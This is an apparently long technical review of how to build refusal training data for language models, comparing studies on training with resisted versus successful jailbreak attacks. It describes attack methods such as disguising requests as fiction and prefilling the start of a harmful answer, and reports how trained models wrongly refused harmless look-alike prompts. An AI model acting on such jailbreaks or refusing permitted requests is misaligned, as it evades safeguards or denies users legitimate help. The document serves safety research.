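Adversarial data collection is a closer parallel. People write questions to fool a model, and many of the questions fail, much like resisted attacks. Researchers then have to decide whether to train on the failed questions too.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) kept examples the model already got right in its training data. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Over three rounds, writers tried to produce statements that the current model would misjudge. The model's answer matched the writer's label on about four in five of the collected examples, and the training set of nearly 163,000 included these. The test sets contained only model errors that other people had verified.

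When Nie and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, training on verified mistakes worked much better than training on unverified examples, which left the model at chance level in the later rounds. This favours training on failures, but the sets differed both in whether the examples had fooled the model and in whether anyone had checked their labels. The test also consisted entirely of verified mistakes, so it resembled that training set more closely. Nie and colleagues note that examples which didn't fool the model can still be useful, but this experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

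Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a cleaner comparison. They randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Each worker wrote five questions about a short passage. If *k* of the five fooled the model, one training set received those *k*, and another received *k* drawn at random from the same five. For questions written against a model called BERT, each set had about 11,300 questions, and the two sets had the same number from any given passage.

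Models trained on the random set did clearly better on ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues trained three kinds of model on each set and tested them on twelve outside datasets. In all 36 comparisons, the model trained on the random set gave more answers that were exactly correct than the model trained only on questions that had fooled BERT. For RoBERTa, the average advantage was 4.6 percentage points. On three outside sets of adversarial questions, the two versions of RoBERTa were within two points of each other, so including the questions that BERT had answered correctly did little harm to robustness.

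The passages had an average of at least 3.3 fooling questions out of five, so roughly two-thirds or more of the random set had also fooled BERT. The study therefore shows the benefit of replacing up to about a third of the failures with successes. It doesn't show how a training set made up only of successes would perform, so it isn't evidence that easy questions are better than hard ones.

The benefit has two likely causes. First, selecting failures removes the kinds of question that the model is good at. Among the held-out questions for BERT, 103 in the random set began with "when", compared with only 50 in the set that fooled the model. Second, selecting failures also selects labelling errors, because a correct answer will usually be marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong. Workers independently checked only about a fifth of the questions, although the team discarded the work of anyone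 who made too many mistakes.

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the process of trying to fool a model explains their results better than success in fooling it does. This is encouraging for resisted attacks, which come from the same process as successful ones. But models trained on questions written without any model to fool usually did better still on the outside datasets, so trying to fool a model did not in itself make the questions good training data for ordinary use.

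Adversarial data did better in a longer experiment. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, collected 20 rounds of inference examples about ten passages. They updated one model after every round so that writers always faced its latest version. Other workers checked all the labels, and the team kept the verified examples whether or not they had fooled the model. After four rounds, a model trained on ordinary examples was the most accurate, but after twenty, the model trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples.

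As the updated model became harder to fool, a growing share of the new examples were ones it had resisted. The new data still helped after the benefit of ordinary examples had levelled off, possibly because the adversarial examples were more varied in wording and sentence structure. Wallace and colleagues never trained a version without the resisted examples, so the result shows that a model can perform well when they are kept, but not how much they contributed. The advantage over ordinary examples also disappeared on two outside test sets.

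### Where the comparison with refusals breaks down

If a model is learning to recognize requests it should refuse, an attack it already resisted is an easy positive example. Hard-negative mining selects negative examples, which here are benign requests. The hard ones resemble attacks, and the model wrongly refuses them. The advice to look for hard negatives therefore applies most directly to over-refusal.

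Easy positives can be the better choice in metric learning. In *Improved Embeddings with Easy Positive Triplet Mining*, Xuan, Stylianou and Pless (2019) paired each anchor with the most similar image from its own class. On a collection of car photographs, accuracy rose as they increased the number of images per class to choose from, up to about sixteen. Accuracy fell when they used the least similar image instead. They argue that forcing very different images of one class together erases real variety within the class. However, these easy positives always came with negatives from other classes, which gave the loss something to correct, and a batch containing only resisted attacks lacks that contrast.

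Saving computing time is also a weaker reason to skip already-resisted attacks when training a model to refuse. Few developers have billions of such attacks, and training on a few thousand extra examples takes little compute.

The largest difference is that language models learn whole responses rather than a single decision. The loss for a refusal is the sum of −log *p* over its tokens, so every token the model did not predict with certainty adds to the gradient. Suppose a model refuses an attack 98% of the time and gives each of the 40 tokens in a recorded refusal a probability of 80%. The push on each token is one minus its probability, so the pushes add up to 8, compared with 0.02 for the decision to refuse. An attack the model almost always refuses can therefore still produce a large gradient, most of which concerns the wording of the refusal.

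The small figure for the decision is nevertheless correct on average if the refusals are the model's own. Let *q* be the probability that the model refuses, which is the sum of the probabilities π(*y*) of all possible refusals *y*. Averaging the gradient over refusals sampled from the model at temperature 1 gives

Σ (π(*y*) / *q*) ∇log π(*y*) = ∇log *q* = (1 − *q*)∇*s*,

where the sum runs over all refusals, ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights, and *s* is now the model's score for refusing. The pushes towards particular wordings cancel, and only the push towards refusing remains. If the model always refuses, that is zero too.

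The training updates cancel out only when the refusals are fresh samples from the current model. If a developer stores one refusal for each attack and trains on it repeatedly, the model also learns that particular wording. When a person or another model wrote the refusals, the updates don't cancel even at the first step, so training can change the model's style considerably while barely changing how often it refuses.

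## What happens when a model is trained on its own refusals?

Developers who keep resisted attacks as positive examples usually sample answers from the model, discard the bad ones and fine-tune the model on the rest. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) did this over four rounds while a second model learned to write better attacks.

### Training an attacker and its target together

The attacker and the target both began as the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which Ge and colleagues had fine-tuned to follow instructions but not specifically to refuse. They also wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts, set some aside for testing and used the rest to teach the attacker to write variations on a given prompt. Each round then had five steps:

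1. The attacker receives attacks that succeeded earlier and writes similar new ones.
2. The target answers each new attack, normally once.
3. Two reward models, which are networks that predict human ratings, score each answer for safety and for helpfulness.
4. Attacks whose answers score low on safety become training data for the attacker.
5. Answers that score high on both scales become training data for the target, together with the attacks that prompted them.

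The attacker therefore learns from successful attacks, and the target learns mainly from attacks it resisted.

The helpfulness threshold removes many plain refusals. One attack asked for a tweet saying that a named person must be on hard drugs because everyone in San Francisco is. The target called this a harmful stereotype and declined to help. Its answer scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so the filter dropped it. Another attack asked what people who wanted to skip taxes should ask their accountant. The target replied that skipping taxes is illegal and listed questions about legal ways to save. That answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so the filter kept it. When Ge and colleagues varied the thresholds, 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness worked best, though the results changed little across the values they tried.

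On the test attacks, the share of answers that the safety reward model classified as violations fell from 31.4% to 15.4% after one round and 4.8% after four, a relative drop of 84.7%. The same reward model had selected the training data, so the target model may have learned partly to give answers that the reward model overrates. Human raters found a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%.

The design can't show how much of this came from the resisted attacks. The starting model had almost no safety training, so many kinds of safety data might have helped, and Ge and colleagues trained no comparison model on corrected answers to the successful attacks. They also changed the source of the answers between rounds. In the first round, they added answers that the target wrote after reading a safety preamble, which could include safe answers to attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In the last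 round, they drew several answers per attack, so one good answer was enough for an attack to enter the training set.

Many of the "resisted" attacks probably also got harmful answers at a high rate. About 30% of the attacker's new prompts succeeded in each of the first two rounds, and a single safe answer was usually enough to pass the filter. When an attack often works, training on a safe answer to it still has harmful behavior to correct.

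In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a similar loop to conversations of up to five turns. In the first round, they used a safety prompt to rewrite the target's harmful replies, and in later rounds they sampled the target repeatedly. They then built preference pairs from the conversations with the highest and lowest rewards, so their results don't show what the high-reward conversations contribute alone.

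Guo and colleagues reran MART on two 7-billion-parameter chat models and tested them on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Ge and colleagues hadn't tested MART on such prompts. After three rounds, wrongful refusals fell from 28.3% to 25.5% for Zephyr and from 34.0% to 27.1% for Llama 2. These figures suggest that MART needn't increase over-refusal, but they call for some caution because Guo and colleagues report over-refusal for their own method inconsistently, as a 5.62% rise in the text and a fall in the table.

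### Refusals that the model writes when told to refuse

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) extended training on self-generated refusals to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Training for reasoning can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Lee and colleagues supposed that such a model could still recognise harm, even in requests it would normally comply with.

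The researchers put a short instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, then removed any unsafe responses. For training, the researchers paired each remaining response, including its reasoning, with the original prompt without the instruction, so that the model would learn to refuse without being told. The training data also included the model's ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

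The table compares ThinkSafe with other methods on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model. DirectRefusal adds the same fixed piece of reasoning to existing refusals, while SafeChain and STAR-1 use responses from larger models. The harmful share is the mean over three sets of harmful prompts.

| Training | Harmful answers | XSTest prompts refused | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.0% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
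| DirectRefusal | 18.1% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| SafeChain | 38.9% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| STAR-1 | 18.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6% | 1.2% | 78.4% |

Lee and colleagues measure safety by averaging four failure rates: the three shares of harmful answers and the refusal rate on XSTest. ThinkSafe had the lowest average on six of the seven models in the main comparison. On the seventh, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, STAR-1 was safer but led to less accurate reasoning. Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training data and scored the harmful answers, which could make ThinkSafe look safer than it is, but the results hardly changed when a different classifier filtered the data.

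Training models on their own refusals instead of another model's helped preserve their reasoning but did not make them safer. Lee and colleagues trained two small models on their own refusals and on each other's. The combined failure rate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B fell by 14.3 percentage points with refusals from Qwen3-1.7B and by 8.0 points with its own. But training on the other model's refusals consistently damaged reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of accuracy with DeepSeek's refusals and only half a point with its own.

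A likely reason is that text the model didn't write is less predictable to it, so training on that text has to change more than the decision to refuse. Perplexity measures this unpredictability, and its inverse is the typical probability the model gives each token. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's training responses had a perplexity of 1.55, or a typical token probability of about 65%, and STAR-1's had 7.35, or about 14%.

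### A test with attacks the model already resisted

ThinkSafe's main results don't isolate resisted attacks, because the instruction also makes the model refuse attacks that would otherwise succeed. In a further experiment that comes much closer, Lee and colleagues left out the instruction, sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. An attack that succeeds 50% of the time has a 3% chance of passing this filter, and one that succeeds 10% of the time has a 59% chance, so the remaining attacks were mostly ones the model reliably resisted.

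Training Qwen3-8B on its own refusals didn't help. Its combined failure rate was 19.6% before training and 21.3% afterwards, compared with 4.5% for ThinkSafe. This is the most direct evidence that a model gains little robustness from attacks it already resists, but it doesn't show whether such examples protect refusals during later training on other tasks. The gap with ThinkSafe also has more than one possible cause, because ThinkSafe's instruction changes both the content of the refusals and which attacks get one.

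Lee and colleagues' theory fits the result. Let α be the probability that the model's response to a prompt passes the safety filter. Training on the responses that pass moves the model towards a new distribution, which contains only safe responses in their original proportions. The distance between the two distributions, by a standard measure called KL divergence, is

−log α.

Of all distributions made up only of safe responses, this one is the closest to the original. The distance is 0.69 for an attack the model resists half the time, 0.02 for one it resists 98% of the time, and zero for one it always resists. The filter that required five safe responses therefore selected the prompts from which the model could learn least.

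SafeChain applied the same five-response rule to a larger model, so its data consists of prompts that another model handled safely. Training Qwen3-8B on this data raised its combined failure rate to 29.4%. SafeChain differs in other ways too, but the result does not support the idea that training a model on attacks another model resisted is safer than training it on attacks it resisted itself.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence that training helps most where it changes the outcome. In its method, OPSA, the model answers a harmful prompt without any instruction to refuse, while a frozen copy that is given such an instruction supplies target probabilities for each next token. Before training, Fu and colleagues measured how often each of three instructions turned an unsafe answer from the frozen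 copy into a safe one. The rates ranged from 9% to 78% across three models. In every model, instructions that changed more answers led to less harmful behaviour after training. Three instructions are a small sample, but the result is plausible because an instruction that never changed an answer would add refusals only where the model already refused.

### The opening words and the rest of the refusal

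When developers first teach a model to refuse, they mainly change how its answers begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a test set of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". These opening words largely determine the rest of the answer. When Qi and colleagues made the base model, which had no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument, in which the later words of a refusal contribute little to the gradient when training starts from a base model.

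A model that already refuses gives these opening words a probability close to 1, so most of the gradient from its own refusals falls on the later wording. As the previous section showed, these gradients cancel on average only if the samples are fresh and drawn at temperature 1. Developers often train on stored samples drawn at a lower temperature, which can narrow the model's style. At temperature *T*, the model picks a token with probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), where *p* is the token's probability at temperature 1. Suppose that after declining, a model quotes the law 70% of the time and suggests a safe alternative 30% of the time, and that a single token decides between them. If developers sample at temperature 0.7, as Ge and colleagues normally did, and the model learns to match the samples exactly, it will quote the law 77% of the time after one round and 97% after four, even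 though nobody judged the safe alternative to be worse. A helpfulness filter like MART's could counter this drift by favouring answers that suggest alternatives.

Much of the training signal in ordinary fine-tuning also comes from tokens that don't determine whether the model refuses. Fu and colleagues compared Qwen3-0.6B's token probabilities with and without a safety instruction on 500 harmful examples. The differences were largest in the first ten tokens and faded after about thirty. The largest involved words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and formatting marks that begin a document. A model trained with the ThinkSafe method had learned to avoid several of the compliant openings but not the formatting marks. Fu and colleagues attribute this to supervised fine-tuning giving every token the same weight. OPSA produces little gradient where the model and the instructed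 copy already agree, and it balanced safety and reasoning better than ThinkSafe on all five models Fu and colleagues tested.

When a model reasons before it answers, the words that determine its response may come well after the first few. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the user's intent before deciding how to respond. Safety training changed its probabilities throughout the assessment, with the largest change near the decision. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals used to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, the combined failure rate rose from 29.5% to 44.4%, roughly the rate before any training. But Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer without the reasoning. Even so, a developer who stores only the final refusal may be discarding the reasoning, which could be the most useful part.

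### Own refusals and fixed templates

*Refuse without Refusal* tested how the wording of refusals affects harmless requests. The experiments used base models, 1,024 ordinary training examples and 256 harmful prompts with refusals. The harmful prompts stayed the same while the form of the refusals changed. Llama-3.1-8B gave these results:

| Refusals in the training data | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
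|---|---|
| Stock statement, then a reason | 39% |
| A neutral "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then a reason | 55% |
| A reason, then the stock statement | 60% |
| A reason alone | 71% |

Removing the stock statement reduced safety only slightly. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, the model complied with an average of 21% when trained on full refusals and 20% when trained on reasons alone. On plain harmful requests, compliance stayed at 2% on one set and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

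The neutral phrase, though unrelated to refusing, reduced helpfulness almost as much as the stock refusal statement did, so the harm seems to come partly from repetition. In another version, only training prompts containing the word "shoot", about a fifth of the total, received the stock statement. The model then answered 72% of harmless prompts about shooting, such as shooting photographs, compared with 88% when no refusal had the statement. Its answers to harmless prompts with most of the other trigger words barely changed.

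DirectRefusal's results also suggest that training on fixed templates can make a model refuse harmless prompts. The smallest Qwen3 model refused 83.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts after DirectRefusal training, compared with 6.4% after ThinkSafe. The two methods use different training data, however, so the template may not account for the whole gap.

A model's own refusals can be as repetitive as a template. If 96% of them open in one of two ways, a large batch of resisted attacks will repeat those openings thousands of times. *Refuse without Refusal* trained base models that had not already learned to refuse, so the effect may be smaller in a model that already refuses. Developers who keep resisted attacks can reduce the risk by removing the stock opening and keeping the reason, which should name what is wrong with the particular request. With specific reasons, Llama-3.1-8B answered 80% of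 the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 66% with generic ones.

### Teaching a model to refuse partway through an answer

Models nearly always refuse at the start of a response, so they have little practice at stopping later. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) sent 800 attack prompts to Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model refused 441 times within the first five tokens and only twice after that. Attackers can exploit this by supplying the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Qi and colleagues found that the success rate of such attacks on safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer.

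Yuan and colleagues put a random-length part of a harmful answer before each refusal in the training data, so that the model had to break off and decline. They also trained the model to predict the word "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer. Neither change taught the model to produce the harmful text, because the loss excluded those tokens.

They used Llama-3-70B without instruction tuning for the main comparison and measured the average success rate of six kinds of attack.

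| Safety training | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals at the start | 70.6% | 18.8% |
| Refusals at any position | 8.8% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus 200 benign look-alikes | 13.2% | 18.0% |

Most of the gain came from training the model to predict "sorry" at every position. This lowered the average success rate of four attacks that need no access to the model's internals from 63.6% to 17.6%. Training with harmful beginnings alone lowered it only to 55.8%.

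The method also worked on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had already been through extensive safety training, reducing the average attack success rate from 34.9% to 2.2%. Further safety training can therefore help a model that already refuses, provided the training covers situations where the model would still fail. A developer could turn a resisted attack into such a situation by adding the beginning of a harmful answer before the refusal. If the model never produced a harmful answer to that prompt, the text would have to come from elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues got theirs from a smaller Llama model they had trained to be harmful.

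When the training data included no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the model refused nearly two-thirds of the harmless test prompts. Adding 200 such prompts eliminated the increase in these refusals and reduced robustness only slightly. But those 200 prompts came from XSTest, and the test used the rest of XSTest, so adding them may work less well for other kinds of harmless requests.

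## What happens when training uses only the attacks that got through?

Developers who leave out resisted attacks train only on prompts that exposed a failure. The harmful answer can't be the training target, so each prompt needs a safe response from elsewhere. Researchers have taken that response from the model's other rollouts on the same prompt, from its refusal when the same request was made in plain words, or from another model.

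### The hardest half and a random half

Gupta and colleagues had each model, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, imitate its own safe rollouts. They used only the prompts that the model failed on some of the time. This excluded the prompts it always resisted, as well as the few it always failed on, which had no safe rollout to imitate.

They then trained some copies of each model on the half of this pool with the highest harmful rates, and others on a random half. The lowest harmful rate in the first half was about 9% for the 8B model and 12.5% for the 3B model. Prompts that appeared in both halves had the same target in both. They trained further copies on the same halves with one benign look-alike added for each attack. The table shows the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded and the refusal rates on two sets of look-alikes, one from WildJailbreak and one from a second collection, WildGuardMix.

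| Training | Attack success, 8B | Look-alikes refused, 8B | Attack success, 3B | Look-alikes refused, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4%, 20.2% | 20.1% | 14.3%, 21.8% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8%, 80.4% | 1.1% | 90.0%, 94.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6%, 74.3% | 0.9% | 91.4%, 92.3% |
| Hardest half, with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 3.4% | 66.2%, 72.5% |
| Random half, with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0%, 39.8% | 6.8% | 52.4%, 54.5% |

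Training on attacks alone stopped most attacks, but the models then refused at least 74% of look-alikes. They also refused more ordinary harmless prompts, with the rate rising from 4.5% to between 32% and 36% for the 8B model and from 5.1% to between 44% and 55% for the 3B model. A control run on harmless prompts alone had a much smaller effect, so the attacks caused most of the rise. As in the burglary example, a model trained only on attacks is never penalized for refusing everything.

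Adding look-alikes cut refusals of ordinary harmless prompts to 14–19%, but it also let more attacks through. On WildGuardMix, a second set of attacks, this cancelled most of the benefit for the 8B model. These attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time against the untrained model and under 1% after training on attacks alone. With look-alikes added, the rate was 2.9% for the hardest half and 4.4% for the random half. Gupta and colleagues write that attack success on all three of their safety tests stayed well below the starting model's after mixing, but 2.9% is only slightly below the starting rate and 4.4% is above it.

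### Better prompts or a stronger push?

When the training data included look-alikes, both models let through about three percentage points fewer attacks after training on the hardest half than after training on the random half. They also refused 11 to 19 points more look-alikes. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier attacks in the random half may teach the model to distinguish attacks from look-alikes more finely.

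A simpler explanation is that the random half pushes the model towards refusal less strongly than the hardest half. The published distribution for the 8B model implies an average harmful rate of about 21% in a random half and a little under 40% in the hardest half. If each prompt pushes in proportion to its harmful rate, as in the earlier estimate, the random half would push only a little more than half as hard. That alone would let more attacks through and cause fewer wrongful refusals, even if the model were no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

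The results are at least compatible with this. Training the 8B model on the random half with look-alikes stopped 3.6 points of WildJailbreak attacks but lost 7.6 points on look-alikes. Switching to the hardest half stopped another 2.8 points of attacks but lost another 19 points on look-alikes. On the 3B model, the loss on look-alikes per point of attacks stopped also rose, from 2.9 points to 4.1. Both runs could therefore lie on a single curve, where each further gain in robustness brings a larger loss on look-alikes.

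Gupta and colleagues saved the model after every 50 prompts, so one could check this by taking the hardest-half run at an earlier stage, when its attack success rate matched that of the random half, and comparing how often the two models refused look-alikes. If the refusal rates also matched, the choice of prompts would matter only through how strongly it pushed the model toward refusing.

Prompt order is another possible cause, because the model saw the hardest half in descending order of harmful rate and the random half in random order. Each result also comes from a single training run, though it is reassuring that each effect had the same direction in both models.

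### What the random half can say about resisted attacks

None of these runs included prompts that never led to a harmful answer. The random half is still a rough proxy for including resisted attacks, because many of its prompts almost never lead to one. About 31% of the prompts in the 8B model's pool had a harmful rate below 5%. On average, half of the prompts in a random half come from the easier half of the pool, where the model gave a harmful answer only about 4% of the time.

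As a proxy, the comparison suggests that replacing hard attacks with ones the model nearly always resists makes the model less robust but also less prone to refuse look-alikes. By extrapolation, attacks the model never failed on would probably continue the trend, since their estimated harmful rate is 0.3%, less than a tenth of the rate in the easier half.

It also doesn't test the choice most developers face. Gupta and colleagues held the number of attacks fixed, so every easy prompt in the random half replaced a harder one. A developer can instead add resisted attacks without removing any that got through. This would keep the corrections for the successful attacks, but it might increase over-refusal instead of reducing it, because training on each resisted attack still ties refusal a little more closely to that attack's surface features.

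### Borrowing the refusal of the plain request

When a model refuses a plainly worded request but answers a disguised version, training can reuse the refusal it has already written. Irpan and colleagues do this when they apply consistency training to jailbreaks, using that refusal as the target response to the disguised prompt. Suppose a model won't explain how to get into a neighbour's email account, but does explain it in a scene for a crime novel. Training pairs the crime-novel prompt with the model's refusal of the plain request.

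Irpan and colleagues disguised each harmful request in HarmBench, a standard collection, in several ways, such as using role-play or hiding it in a long list of harmless requests. They filtered out the attacks the model resisted. They also removed requests the model answered even without a disguise, because consistency training on those harmful answers would make the model consistently unsafe.

They give no separate reason for dropping resisted attacks, but the method suggests one. Suppose the model already declines the crime-novel prompt but offers to write the scene without the technical steps. Consistency training would replace this reply with a refusal that ignores the novel. The attack would still fail, but the user would get less help.

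The study compared four ways of using such pairs of plain and disguised prompts:

- Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own fresh refusals.
- Supervised fine-tuning on responses from the previous generation of model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- Preference training, with the refusal of the plain request as the better response to the disguised prompt and the model's harmful answer as the worse one.
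- Activation training, which uses no responses at all.

Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer for each token. The fourth method reduces the average of

‖*h*(disguised) − *h*₀(plain)‖²,

where *h* is an activation in the model under training and *h*₀ is the matching activation in a frozen copy of the original. The average runs over all layers, but only over the tokens with which both prompts end. The aim is for the model to be in the same internal state when it begins to answer, whichever version of the request it has read.

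These results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm is a set of unambiguously harmful requests, which Irpan and colleagues combined with jailbreaks. WildGuardTest contains jailbreak attempts that people labelled.

| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | WildGuardTest attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | WildJailbreak look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
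| Own fresh refusals | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Older model's responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Preference pairs | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Training on fresh refusals stopped attacks about as well as training on preference pairs, and both made the model refuse many more look-alikes. The fall from 98.1% to 73.1% is much too large to be due to chance, even though the test had only 105 prompts. The XSTest results are less certain because that test had 86 prompts and the 95% confidence intervals before and after training on fresh refusals overlap.

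How much helpfulness fell depended heavily on the model. For Gemma 2 27B, training on fresh refusals cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 3.5%, while the rate of answering harmless prompts fell by only two or three percentage points. Training only on failures therefore doesn't always cause severe over-refusal, even without look-alikes in the training data. Gupta and colleagues saw far worse over-refusal when they trained on attacks alone, but they used a single training setting. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates and chose the run with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on separate data. Even so, some of the Gemini settings they didn't choose had smaller effects on both safety and helpfulness.

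Neither source of refusals was consistently better. Training on the older model's responses left Gemini more helpful but less robust than training on its own. For Gemma 3 27B, using an older model's responses had the opposite effect. Attacks on ClearHarm succeeded 6.1% of the time instead of 11.0%, but the model answered only 69.9% of look-alikes instead of 89.4%.

Activation training had the smallest side effects, but its benefits were the least reliable. It cut attack success on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5% for Gemma 2 27B without making the model answer fewer harmless prompts, but only from 88.8% to 72.4% for Gemma 3 4B. Irpan and colleagues speculate that this training teaches the model to detect fewer unsafe prompts, with fewer false alarms.

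All this evidence concerns how to train on failures. Irpan and colleagues report no results for a model trained on the unfiltered pairs, so we can't tell from their work whether dropping the resisted attacks helped.

### An objective that makes the filter less important

A different version of consistency training largely ignores resisted attacks without anyone having to remove them. In the method of Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, the model in training answers the disguised prompt itself, at every step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain request and assigns a probability to each token of that answer. Training reduces the average of

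log π(*y*ₜ | disguised prompt) − log π₀(*y*ₜ | plain request),

where *y*ₜ is the next token of the answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy, and both also see the earlier tokens of the answer. The setup resembles OPSA from the previous section, except that the frozen copy sees the plain request where OPSA gives it an instruction to refuse.

If the model complies with the disguised prompt, the frozen copy gives the opening words a very low probability and the difference is large. If the model refuses with "I can't help with that" and gives the opening token a probability of 95%, while the frozen copy gives it 97%, the difference is about −0.02. A resisted attack therefore contributes little unless the two refusals differ in wording. If the model starts to fail on an attack it used to resist, the difference grows and training corrects the failure. A filter run once before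 training would have permanently removed that attack.

Han and colleagues trained on only 100 pairs. Their method assumes that the model fails on the disguised version, but before this training, the three models failed on only 32% to 38% of test attacks of the same kind. If the training pairs were similar, the model already resisted the attacks in around two-thirds of them.

On these fixed test attacks, the new method and ordinary consistency training both cut success to between 0% and 4%. The methods differed more against an adaptive attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model that Han and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning against each target in turn. It broke the untrained models on 97% of held-out harmful behaviours on average. Against ordinary consistency training, it succeeded on about 12% for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% against the new method. (The abstract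 gives a worse average for ordinary consistency training than these results imply.)

On a third model, gpt-oss-20b, the two methods made the model about equally robust, but ordinary consistency training caused more over-refusal and reduced accuracy on three general tests to single digits. Part of that damage may come from the settings, because Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for ordinary consistency training than for their own method, and passed over the same 100 examples nine times.

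### Choosing attacks by what happens inside the model

Two other studies use the model's activations to select attacks. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models that comply with harmful requests. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict whether the model would refuse. In models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and stayed high for most of the reasoning. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

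They score each training prompt by the size of this drop, which is the highest level during the reasoning minus the level at the end. They then fine-tune on the prompts with the largest drops, 700 out of about 40,000. Invented numbers show what the rule selects:

| Attack | Refusal score while reasoning | Score before the answer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recognises the harm, then complies | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
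| Model recognises the harm and refuses | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Model never recognises the harm | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The rule leaves out most resisted attacks, as intended. It also leaves out successful attacks whose disguise worked from the start, because the model was never inclined to refuse them and so that inclination could not drop. The selected prompts should be good for teaching the model to act on a danger it has already noticed, but less useful for teaching it to notice new kinds of danger.

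In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid training on many attacks that the model processes in the same way. They collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with weak safety training, at the end of each prompt. Prompts from different families of attack often produced similar activations. They then picked attacks one at a time, always taking the one whose activations were farthest from those of the attacks already chosen, and trained the model to answer each with one of 20 stock refusals.

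Careful selection beat random selection at every training size, but only slightly. After training on 100 carefully selected attacks, the model explicitly refused 498 of 2,000 WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 461 after training on 100 random ones. On a second test, which combined several jailbreak techniques in each prompt, it refused 940 and 905 respectively. Going from 90 to 100 random attacks added 110 refusals on that second test, so careful selection helped only about as much as adding three random attacks. Kang and colleagues did not test whether the model refused look-alikes.

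Their rule doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeded. It can keep a resisted attack that is unlike the others and drop a successful one that resembles an attack already in the set. This fits the argument from near-miss learning that new attacks are most useful when they are very different from the old ones. However, the small gain suggests that activations at one layer are a crude measure of how different two attacks are.

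### What each rule drops

None of the rules selects exactly the attacks that got through. Each drops some successful attacks as well.

| Rule | Resisted attacks it drops | Successful attacks it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate strictly between 0 and 1 (Gupta and colleagues) | Prompts with no failure in 64 rollouts | Prompts that fail every time |
| Hardest half of that pool (Gupta and colleagues) | Also prompts the model resists more than about nine times in ten | Also the rare failures on those prompts |
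| Plain request refused, disguised one answered (Irpan and colleagues) | All disguised requests that the filter records as resisted | Disguised requests that the model also answers in plain words |
| Largest drop in refusal score (Yin and colleagues) | Those where the score stays high | Those where the score was never high |
| Farthest apart in activations (Kang and colleagues) | Those close to an attack already chosen | Those close to an attack already chosen |

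The last column can matter more than the middle one. Prompts that always fail were rare for the two Llama models, but a model with little safety training could have many. Those prompts would expose its worst weaknesses, and a developer who relied on the model's own safe rollouts would have none to train on for them. Gupta and colleagues suggest getting a safe answer from a stronger model and having the target model rewrite it in its own style.

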